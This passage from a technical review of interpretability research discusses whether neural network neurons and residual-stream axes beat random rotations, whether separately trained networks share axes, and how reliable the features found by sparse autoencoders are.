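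Guda then scrambled different groups of directions while ten models continued 80 short story openings. Scrambling meant applying a fixed random rotation within each group at every generated token, about 70 percent of the way through the network. Scrambling the group with the most variance changed the first token in 64 percent of cases. Scrambling the next group first changed the text at about the sixth token on average, and scrambling 12 random directions first changed it at about the twenty-third.

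The experiment shows that some directions affect the output sooner than others, but it is weaker evidence that the predicted token has a special role. Directions with more variance usually carry larger activations, so scrambling them disturbs the model more, regardless of which direction the method removed first. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean control and proposes repeating the geometric analysis with other tokens as the starting point. In one of the ten models, GPT-OSS 120B, the first two groups also ranked in reverse order by how often the first token changed.

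In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from any given axis. We should therefore expect a nearly right angle by default between the predicted token's direction and the main directions of variation, though Guda also finds the observed angles of 84 to 87 degrees striking.

Even if the result holds up, it concerns a different kind of privilege. If the residual stream were rotated and the weights adjusted to match, the output directions and the directions of greatest variance would rotate too. Guda's structure would therefore remain, but the outliers would disappear from the individual coordinates.

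## Neurons compared with random directions in trained networks

Researchers can also check whether a trained network's neurons do better on some test than randomly rotated axes. The rotation changes only how the activations are described, so the network and its outputs stay the same. These comparisons can't show what caused a difference, but unlike kurtosis, they can test whether single axes carry features a person can name and whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes.

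### Top images and labelled concepts

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this method to compare neurons with random directions. For neuron $i$ they picked the held-out images with the largest $h_i$, and for a random direction $v$ those with the largest $h \cdot v$. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs also looked related in both cases. They concluded that neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, but they judged this by eye from about ten images per direction.

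Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the set $M$ of places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent for the whole dataset, and compared it with the set $L$ of places labelled with a concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

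A unit counted as a detector for the concept it overlapped most if this overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a concept covers 2 percent of all pixels, a unit reaches the threshold when about 19 percent of its marked area falls on the concept, compared with 2 percent by chance.

Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found that the number dropped in both.

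The longer paper also contains the best evidence on why the two groups disagreed. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset that direction overlapped with the concept less than the best neuron did.

To see how this can happen, suppose two neurons each detect a different feature. Each feature is present in 200,000 images, never together with the other, and its strength in those images follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The direction $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ responds to both features. On average, about nine images with the first feature produce a response above 8, but fewer than one with the second does. Nearly all of the top ten images would therefore show the first feature, even though about 40 percent of all images with a response above 1 show the second.

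Szegedy and colleagues were probably right about what they saw, but the images that most strongly activate a direction are a poor test of whether it represents one thing. They acknowledged that their analysis didn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs. For AlexNet and this list of concepts, the overlap scores are much better evidence, and they favour neurons over random directions.

The scores count distinct concepts, so they penalise a set of axes if several detect the same thing, even if each is easy to interpret. They also leave out concepts that nobody labelled. When human raters checked the automatic labels for the interpretable units in this layer, they accepted 71 percent. More importantly, a random rotation is a weak baseline. Scoring higher than one shows that the neurons aren't arbitrary, but some other rotation might match the concepts far better.

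Neuron axes are easier to interpret, but later layers don't necessarily need them. Zhou and colleagues rotated the pooled output of the last convolutional layer and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy was 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent after retraining without a rotation. The rotation came after the ReLU, so the next weight matrix could reverse it. Rotating a layer before its ReLU did far more damage in the experiments described earlier.

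Zhou and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit using its statistics over a batch of images, greatly reduced the number of interpretable units. They suggest that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. But batch normalisation treats each unit separately and leaves the ReLU in place, so the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect this.

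### Do separate networks share neurons?

Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet from three new random starts and found similar numbers of interpretable units each time, but the networks could still have learned different neurons. To test whether two networks learn the same neurons, Brown and colleagues recorded both networks' activations on the same images and paired up their neurons to maximize the total covariance between partners. On their scale, a score near 1 would mean that the networks had nearly the same neurons in a different order.

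Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, from the standard width up to 32 times wider. The score stayed well below 1 and hardly changed with width. This was somewhat surprising, because other researchers had found that wide networks can be merged by reordering their neurons and averaging their weights, with an increase in error of less than 2 percentage points. Merging apparently works because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights better, rather than because they have the same neurons. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also became less harmful with width when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

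Two untrained networks had a higher matching score than two trained ones, except in the narrowest networks. Brown and colleagues count this as evidence against convergence. It shows that training makes neurons more varied, but a high matching score doesn't require special axes. Suppose two networks each have 100 neurons that respond to mixtures of the same two uncorrelated quantities, spread evenly over the possible mixtures. Neighbouring neurons are 3.6 degrees apart, so every neuron has a partner in the other network within 1.8 degrees, with a correlation above 0.999. The matches would still be very good after a random rotation of either network. Untrained networks might score highly for a similar reason, if their neurons vary in only a few ways.

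A test for shared axes therefore needs a comparison with rotated ones, which Khosla and Williams provide. Their soft matching score also works for networks of different sizes. If the networks have $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, with responses $x_i$ and $y_j$, the score is

$$s(X, Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \text{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where the entries of $P$ are non-negative, each row adds up to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. Every neuron has to spend its whole share on partners, and no partner can accept more than its own share.

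The limit on partners prevents large networks from scoring as similar to everything. For example, suppose two networks have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six. If every neuron could be matched to its best partner without limit, both small networks would match the large one perfectly, even though their score with each other is 0. Under soft matching, the copies of a small network's three neurons can be matched to only half of that network's total share, so its score with the large network is 0.5.

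Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and recomputed the score. It fell steadily in comparisons between ResNet20 networks with different random seeds, between ResNet20 and VGG16 (another convolutional architecture), and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The score fell in both early and late layers.

This result seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. A difference in networks is an unlikely explanation, since both groups used ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Brown and colleagues measured how close the match was to perfect, while Khosla and Williams tested whether it was better than the match after a rotation. A typical neuron can have only a mediocre match in another network and still have a better one than a random direction would. On this reading, training favours some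 axes over others without settling on a unique set.

Khosla and colleagues reported consistent axes in networks trained on images or sounds with different learning objectives, and in several kinds of brain data. In brain imaging, however, an axis is usually a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. Consistent voxels show that different brains are organised in similar ways, but not that they have similar neurons.

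Researchers can also read too much into scores that depend on the axes. In their earlier paper, Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs. Linear regression, which ignores the choice of axes, barely distinguished the models. Soft matching rated convolutional networks closer than transformers to the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. Khosla and Williams count this in favour of soft matching. But they compared the last layer before each classifier's output, and in a transformer this comes from the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary by construction. The transformers may have scored lower for that reason alone, even if their representations were equally brain-like.

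### Twelve language models

The most thorough test in language models also concerns the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues studied 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba, which has a residual stream but no attention. The models are small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

Researchers compared each model's axes with units in other models, voxels in the brain's language areas, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each of these targets, they chose the single axis with the strongest correlation on one part of the data, then measured its correlation on another part. The separate data is needed because the best of a thousand candidates will correlate well with the target on the data used to pick it, even if all of them are noise.

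They then repeated the procedure after partial rotations. A rotation $Q$ consists of turns in separate planes, and the partial rotation $Q^\alpha$ multiplies the angle of each turn by $\alpha$. The axes range from the native ones at $\alpha = 0$ to random ones at $\alpha = 1$. If the native axes were arbitrary, changing $\alpha$ would not affect the results.

The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with the other 11 models and with a second copy trained from another seed, using 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation, a difference of 0.021 before rounding (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two copies of Pythia matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the representations more similar without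 noticeably increasing the advantage of the native axes over rotated ones.

The brain data came from two experiments in which people read the same sentences. Rotation reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These values are low partly because the data are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, which the researchers selected for this test, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1.

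The linguistic tests used pairs of correct and incorrect sentences or word forms, and human ratings of words.

| Property | Native minus random | Models in which native was higher | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
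| Perceptual ratings, such as how visible a thing is | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Bau and colleagues' experiment left open whether some rotation could do better than the native axes. De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation whose axes best matched each target, and it beat the native axes in every model on every target (last column). They call the native axes "partially canonical" because these axes do better than random ones but fall well short of the best ones.

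The large gap to the best rotation needs careful interpretation, because for a single property the rotation only has to point one axis in the direction that predicts it. Its score therefore mostly shows that such a direction exists. De Varda and colleagues also found one rotation that served all 16 linguistic tests almost as well as 16 separate rotations did, which answers the objection that the native axes have to serve every test at once. But the tests involve only 23 variables and the models have hundreds or thousands of residual coordinates, so a single rotation had more than enough axes to give each variable its own.

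The brain comparison is more demanding because one rotation has to suit hundreds of voxels. When the researchers included all language voxels instead of only the most reliable ones, the correlations in the two experiments were 0.037 and 0.036 for random axes, 0.044 and 0.047 for native axes, and 0.057 and 0.067 for the best rotation. In both experiments, the correlation for native axes was about a third of the way from the random value to the best one.

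### How much a small difference means

The correlations of 0.27 for a native axis and 0.25 for a random one are very close. Squaring them shows that one native axis predicts roughly 7 percent of a target unit's variance, and one random axis roughly 6 percent. A researcher would therefore learn only slightly more from single coordinates of the residual stream than from random directions.

The difference was positive for all 12 pairs of models, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005, the lowest the researchers' test can produce with 12 pairs. This slightly overstates the evidence, because every pair includes a Pythia-160M model and several of the other models come from the same family. The average difference was also positive in all 32 combinations of four layer depths and eight targets, and statistically significant in 28 of them.

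A few unusually large coordinates could produce such a difference even if all the others were arbitrary. Suppose one coordinate out of 1,000 has a standard deviation 30 times larger than the rest. A random rotation spreads this coordinate over all the axes, and it then accounts for nearly half the variance of a typical axis. This makes the rotated axes resemble one another and match most targets less well, so the native axes match better even if they aren't meaningful.

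De Varda and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. The first token and final punctuation had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens, which inflated the results, so they left those tokens out. They also standardised every unit, which removes differences in variance if done before the rotation. However, the advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal when they matched units only by positive correlations instead of also accepting negative ones. They trace this to the largest GPT-2 model, in which all units in the late layers share a strong common component.

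Averaging may have the opposite effect, making the native axes' advantage smaller for whole sentences than for single tokens. For the sentences, de Varda and colleagues averaged each coordinate over tokens before making any comparison. A property of the whole text, such as its topic, survives averaging, but one that changes from word to word partly cancels out. Averages are also closer to Gaussian, and Gaussian variables give the least information about their axes. If a coordinate has a kurtosis of 10 and its values at different tokens are independent, its average over 12 tokens has a kurtosis of about 3.6. Real tokens aren't independent, so the drop would be smaller.

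De Varda and colleagues also measured how widely a linear prediction draws on the units. They standardised the units, fitted a regression that predicted each linguistic property from all of them, and computed the kurtosis of the weights. High kurtosis means that a few units have most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated when the regression used the native axes than when it used random ones. The researchers suggest that a concentrated code could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test this. The regression shows where an outside observer can find the information, which may differ from where the model's own layers read it.

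The training results described earlier also suggest that the preference for native axes is separate from general similarity. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the matching scores for native, random and optimal axes peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The gap between native and random axes grew slowly throughout.

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the much stronger claim that the same coordinates already provide a usable set of features without any learned rotation. The method represents a category, such as animals, as a pattern of positive and negative signs over many coordinates, and assigns a token to the category if enough of its signs match. For 175 categories in four language models, the method distinguished members from other tokens with scores of 0.975 to 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

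This shows that signs preserve a lot of information, but random axes would preserve it too. If two vectors are separated by an angle $\theta$, a random axis gives them the same sign with probability

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

In a randomly rotated basis, vectors 60 degrees apart agree on about two thirds of their signs, and vectors at right angles agree on about half. Counting matching signs therefore estimates the angle between two vectors, which doesn't depend on the axes. Nalagatla found that models with random weights lacked some of the structure, which shows that training matters. Finding out whether the axes also matter requires testing a rotated version of the trained model.

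Nalagatla's intervention suggests that categories are spread across many coordinates. Reversing the signs in a category's pattern made the model much less likely to produce words from that category, while reversing other coordinates had almost no effect. But the drop appeared only after reversing about 200 to 500 coordinates together.

### Contravariance and why it leaves out the residual stream

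Separate networks share some axes, which is puzzling if training can produce many different ones. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must be more alike. By their main theorem, two networks that are linearly related at two adjacent layers must share the axes that the task uses at the earlier layer.

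Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the inputs to two ReLU units in one network, and suppose the inputs to the corresponding units in another network are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. In the first network, the next layer's response changes slope along the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, where a unit switches on or off. In the second, it changes slope along $z_1 = z_2$ and $z_1 = -z_2$. A linear map between the two responses can't move these lines. So if the next layers' responses are linearly related and both networks use both units, the inputs can't differ by this rotation.

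The theorem assumes the linear relation, which a second result may explain. Two networks that solve the same task must roughly agree at the output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in networks without redundant units, agreement at the last layer forces the axes to match at the layer before it, then at the one before that, and so on. They call this zippering. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The name comes from an earlier observation that the activations of AlexNet-like networks with different seeds were close to linearly related before each nonlinearity, less so after it, and close again at the next layer.

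Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If the mismatch $e_s$ at layer $s$ is small enough, the share of axes at an earlier layer $r$ that fail to match with accuracy at least $\theta$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{G\, e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^2, \qquad G = L_r L_{r+1} \cdots L_{s-1}.$$

Here $d_r$ is the number of units at layer $r$, and each $L$ limits how much the mismatch can grow from one layer back to the one before. Because $G$ multiplies these limits together, the guarantee is weak in deep networks. With 256 units, $\theta = 0.9$ and every limit equal to 2, the bound is $400e_s^2$ after going back five layers, but about $410{,}000e_s^2$ after ten. Yamins and Nayebi leave estimating these constants for real architectures to future work, so nobody knows yet how much alignment the theorem guarantees in practice.

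Brown and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the conditions fail. If ResNet20 networks met all of them and used nearly all their units, matched neurons would be almost identical, but they aren't. Redundancy is one likely reason, especially in networks 32 times wider than usual. Yamins and Nayebi answer this kind of worry by arguing that networks often use a large share of their axes. As evidence, they point out that larger models keep improving. They present this as a reasonable guess and suggest checking it by pruning layers or retraining them at smaller widths.

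The theory applies to the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers and, in a modified form, to its attention heads. In the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates, it predicts only that two networks are linearly related. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who looked in the residual stream of vision transformers, found no shared axes in 2025.

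The small preference that de Varda and colleagues found there is consistent with the theorem, which allows residual axes to match but doesn't guarantee it. The preference must therefore come from something else, such as Adam or coordinates that take on the selectivity of a few MLP neurons. An effect this small is also easy to miss, which may be why Kapoor and colleagues didn't see it.

De Varda and colleagues note that native axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks and sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They suggest that language may require each unit to serve more purposes. The architecture could equally be responsible, since convolutional layers usually apply a ReLU to each unit and the residual stream does not. Repeating the rotation test on the MLP activations of the same 12 language models would help separate the two explanations. The native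 axes should have a much larger advantage there if the architecture is responsible, but should still fall far short of the best rotation if language is.

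## Finding a sparse basis after training

In the language models that de Varda and colleagues studied, some rotation always matched the targets better than the native axes did. But a rotation of a layer with $d$ units supplies exactly $d$ axes. If the layer represents more than $d$ features, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Take three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

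$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

No direction in the plane is at right angles to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, so no axis can respond only to the first feature, but a nonlinear unit can. The dot product of the activation vector with $d_1$ is 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the unit responds to the first feature alone.

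### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this idea to a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. It turns each activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that direction, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU or something similar, so no strength is negative. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16, 32 and 64 times the number of units as typical dictionary sizes. The classic version minimises

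$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Minimizing the first term alone would not find features. With $2d$ entries, the SAE could use one entry for each neuron's positive values and one for its negative values, and rebuild every vector perfectly. If other directions can rebuild the same vectors with less total activity, the L1 term favors them. Training also has to keep every column at length 1. Otherwise, halving $z$ and doubling the columns would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The same problem undermined Whittington and colleagues' second theorem.

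The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature is present with strength $s$ and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. The SAE then minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best value is

$$z = s - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 comes back as 0.8, and one of strength 0.2 or less disappears.

Newer SAEs limit activity in other ways. Some apply the TopK rule described earlier to $z$. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and leaves values above it unchanged. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types on the residual stream of GPT-2. An L1 SAE with about 62 active entries explained 83.3 percent of the variance in the activations,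 while a TopK SAE with 64 explained 89.2 percent. Shrinkage would produce a gap like this, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose for now that we know the three directions and want to find the strengths. The directions add up to zero, so $d_1 = -d_2 - d_3$, and the vector $d_1$ can be written with the code $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(0, -1, -1)$. The L1 penalty is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Every code for this vector has the form $(1+t,\, t,\, t)$, with penalty $|1+t| + 2|t|$. This is lowest at $t = 0$, so minimizing the penalty selects the code with a single feature.

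Minimizing a sparsity penalty can select the wrong code when two features are present. For example, if three feature directions satisfy $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, the true code $(1, 1, 0)$ and the wrong code $(0, 0, -1)$ produce the same vector, but the true code has a penalty of 2 and the wrong code has a penalty of only 1.

The general condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If no code has more than $k$ non-zero entries, each vector has only one such code as long as

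$$\text{spark} > 2k.$$

If two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and the dictionary would map it to zero. Some set of $2k$ or fewer columns would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than $2k$. In the example, any two directions are independent but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and uniqueness is guaranteed only for codes with one active feature.

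The entries of an SAE's code can't be negative, which excludes $(0, 0, -1)$. Any two codes for the same vector differ by the same amount in all three entries, so exactly one non-negative code contains a zero, and two active features are recoverable. Three equally strong features still cancel to the zero vector, which looks the same as no active features.

Even when only one code fits, a simple encoder may not compute it. For $d_1 + d_2$, the dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU encoder that was exact for one active feature identifies the right two features but gives each half its true strength.

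### Zhou and Klindt's recovery theorem

Zhou and Klindt's alignment theorem, described earlier, required as many neurons as hidden variables. Their Theorem 4.4 covers a classifier with fewer. Here the hidden variables $z$ come first and determine the probability of each class:

$$p(y \mid z) = \text{softmax}(U^* A^* z)_y.$$

The matrix $A^*$ compresses a vector $z$ of $n$ variables into $n'$ numbers, and the classes depend only on those numbers. The theorem assumes that at most $k$ variables are non-zero at a time, that the spark of $A^*$ exceeds $2k$, that the layer has at least $n'$ units, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the part of the activations that the readout uses equals $Az$ for some matrix $A$, and no other vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries gives the same product.

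As in the alignment theorem, the network must reproduce log-odds that are linear in $z$, so the part of its activations that affects the output is also linear. If $Az = 0$, the network predicts equal log-odds for all classes, which is correct only if $A^*z = 0$. The two matrices also have the same rank, so they have the same null space. Spark depends only on the null space, so $A$ has the same spark as $A^*$.

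A corollary gives the condition under which minimising the L1 norm finds the code. For every non-zero vector that $A^*$ sends to zero, the absolute values of any $k$ entries must add up to less than those of the remaining entries. For the three directions, every such vector is a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$. One entry is 1 and the other two add up to 2, so the condition holds for $k = 1$ but fails for $k = 2$.

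Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as an explanation of why SAEs work. One gap in this explanation is that the proof assumes the observer already knows the matrix $A$ when recovering $z$, whereas an SAE must also learn the directions.

The other gap is that the theorem assumes features outnumber units because the task needs only $n'$ combinations of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the task needs more combinations than the layer has units, the best encoder is in general nonlinear, and the recovery result no longer applies. They checked this with a task that needed eight combinations. With two, four or six units, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than a linear one, and with eight or ten both were nearly perfect. The toy models of superposition had to return every feature from fewer neurons, so they are closer to the nonlinear case.

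Zhou and Klindt also tested recovery with 16 variables, eight dimensions and 64 classes. One, two or three variables were active at a time, with strengths drawn from an exponential distribution.

| Recovery method | Result |
|---|---|
| L1 regression with known directions | Nearly perfect with one, two or three active |
| Ordinary linear regression | About half the variance, as expected from 8 of 16 dimensions |
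| Dictionary learning without access to the variables | Average correlation of about 0.86 with one active, notably lower with more |

Eight random directions in eight dimensions are almost certainly independent, so the spark here is 9 and codes with up to four active variables are unique. L1 regression found these codes. The decline in the last row must therefore come from the difficulty of learning the directions, which the theorem does not cover.

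### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger version of this test, with a dictionary size closer to those used on language models. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation vector. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

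When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers think TopK did better because a strict limit for every vector allows fewer alternative solutions.

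In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one vector in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three types recovered between 7 and 9 percent, nearly always the most common ones. Missing a feature that occurs once in 300,000 vectors adds almost nothing to the average error, so minimizing the training loss does little to make a model learn it.

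The spark condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to exact codes. With random directions in 100 dimensions the spark is 101, so exact codes with up to 50 active features are unique, and these vectors had about 20. But when an SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, many dictionaries can fit about equally well.

### Comparisons with neurons and other directions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers evaluate SAE features by comparing them with other sets of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used an automated interpretability test to compare SAE features with the native axes, random directions, principal components and ICA directions. The SAE features were easier to interpret and more monosemantic.

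Also in 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the SAE split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which the researchers considered better units of analysis than the neurons. The neurons were MLP activations, so the baseline in this comparison had a privileged basis.

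Principal components and ICA supply at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so they can't separate features in superposition. It is less clear why SAE features do better than random directions, because the SAE learns both the directions and when each should be inactive. A random direction responds at least slightly to almost every input, which makes it hard to describe wherever it points. A fairer baseline would train an encoder for the random directions.

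Korznikov and colleagues built this baseline for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions. One version froze the decoder at its random starting values and trained only the encoder. A second let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder's weights and trained the decoder. The table gives results for about 160 active entries, except for the frozen decoder's editing score, which is a range over several sparsity levels.

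| | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test transfers SAE entries from one subject to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still answering correctly that Parisians speak French. On automated interpretability, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the version kept near its random start scored 0.88. Another test used the single best entry to detect a concept such as a text's sentiment or language. With 225 active entries, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained one both had an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match any broad concept by chance.

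However, the version that came closest to full training is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. Among 73,728 random directions in this space, the closest to any given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. The small differences in score therefore mainly suggest that inaccurate directions can still score well on the tests. When the decoder was completely random, reconstruction and editing were clearly worse. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

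### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovers the features a network uses, retraining it from a different random initialization should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK SAEs trained on identical data in identical order. They paired the entries of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

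Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 entries, shared 42 percent of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

One unshared entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, so the unshared entries weren't all noise. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

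Gerasimov and colleagues replied in 2026 with a study of 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, trained on one GPT-2 layer. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had such a match, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of the entries were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

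The unstable entries had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. To compensate for this lower activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

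Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable entries describe a shared region of activation space in different ways. They built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. Eighty of the features had general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a direction learned for the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. This fits the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, far too low to guarantee unique codes with eight active features.

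In GPT-2, the unstable directions occupied a similar region across seeds, and this region was somewhat smaller than that of the stable directions. But the region's effective number of dimensions was still about 60 percent of the whole space's, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The researchers acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

They also compared types of SAE on the same layer:

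| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary but the least accurate reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK at matched sparsity, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs reported that more than 90 percent of features were shared. Allowing more active entries makes TopK less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a stronger effect. After a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable with 64 active entries, 56 percent with 128, and almost none with 256.

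A feature can be reproducible without being correct. TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable on GPT-2, but on the artificial data with equally common features, TopK recovered nearly all of the features and BatchTopK almost none. Training runs with different seeds could also share the same error, such as missing the same rare features.

Checking stability can still help detect dictionaries that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could score well on automated interpretability, but very few were stable. Checking stability should also detect the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues kept near their random starting points. If two of these SAEs' directions start from different seeds and turn as far towards the same feature as the constraint allows, their cosine similarity is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, below the threshold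 of 0.7.

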